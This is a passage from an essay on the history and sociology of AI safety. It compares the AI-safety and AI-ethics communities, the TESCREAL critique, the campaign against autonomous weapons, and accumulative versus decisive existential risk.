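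Another approach describes AI safety as the work of a particular group of people. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to warn that members of such a close community may come to think too much alike.

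Ahmed and colleagues say they won't explore parallel communities in depth, and the only one they name is AI ethics. By their description, the founders of ICRAC were outsiders, since they came from robotics, just-war theory and disarmament and met at workshops rather than on forums. Aguirre (2020), writing from inside the community, reported a strong impression that parts of effective altruism doubted the importance of autonomous weapons, though he had never seen the argument written out in detail. This is evidence that the two groups were socially separate for a long time, but they could still have feared the same thing.

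### Opposed traditions

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a continuing quarrel between an AI-ethics community concerned with the harm AI does now and an AI-safety community concerned with threats to human existence. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres take the harshest view of the safety community. In a 2024 paper, they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say the people behind this drive use words like "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They call the ideas involved TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements including singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism.

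If they are right, the fear of superintelligence would belong to the same movement as the attempt to build it. The weapons campaigners, who worried about whom machines would kill, would have more in common with that movement's critics than with people who fear superintelligence. Sharkey's complaint that dreams of AI lead people to trust stupid machines would fit well into their paper.

The history of the campaign is harder to fit into this division. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, labels a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a "TESCREAL donation". FLI published the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons and helped pay for *Slaughterbots*. A critic who distrusts FLI's warnings about superintelligence because of their source would have to decide whether to distrust its campaign against weapons as well. It seems better to judge each argument separately,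 since who paid for the film has no bearing on whether a million quadcopters could kill a million people.

Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. This is good advice about distinction, since a weapon that targets only one type of tank is much easier to test than a general-purpose machine. But the LOCAAS had a defined task, and careful testing would not have answered Asaro's or Altmann's objection to it.

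Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is of little use for understanding the weapons debate. Gubrud took the singularity seriously and wanted a ban, Arkin expected limited machines and opposed one, and some effective altruists considered the whole subject a low priority.

### Catastrophe without superintelligence

Writers on existential risk usually picture one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Writers generally treat those smaller harms as ethical or social problems rather than existential threats.

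Autonomous weapons could contribute to a catastrophe of this second kind. Wars might become more common because they are cheaper, and states might abandon old treaties as they arm. A crisis might then begin between two swarms, without the days diplomats would once have had to settle it. None of these steps requires a machine smarter than a person. So the size of the possible disaster doesn't separate the two concerns as clearly as the word "existential" suggests, a point Bishop had made in 2014. The weakness of the accumulative hypothesis is that almost any harm might add to the total, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

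Concern about autonomous weapons and concern about superintelligence can lead to opposite policies. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think autonomous weapons deserve more attention than they get beside superintelligence, because the danger "requires fewer assumptions" about how technology will develop. They mention ICRAC's call for regulation in 2010 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Their ideal would still be a ban on weapons that kill without direct human involvement, but they believe the time for discussing a full ban is passing. They also oppose the restrictions on AI research that some scientists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want because of what advanced AI might do. They think such restrictions would damage the field without keeping weapons from spreading.

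An argument with fewer assumptions is not necessarily more likely to be right. If an argument rests on three independent assumptions that are each 90 per cent likely, all three hold with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Two independent assumptions that are each 60 per cent likely both hold with probability 36 per cent. The argument about easier wars does not assume superhuman machines, which was a large assumption in 2024. But it does assume, mainly, that leaders hold back from war because their soldiers would die and that robots would spare those soldiers. Both assumptions are plausible, and historians and political scientists can test them against past wars, whereas there is no past example against which to check the argument about superintelligence.
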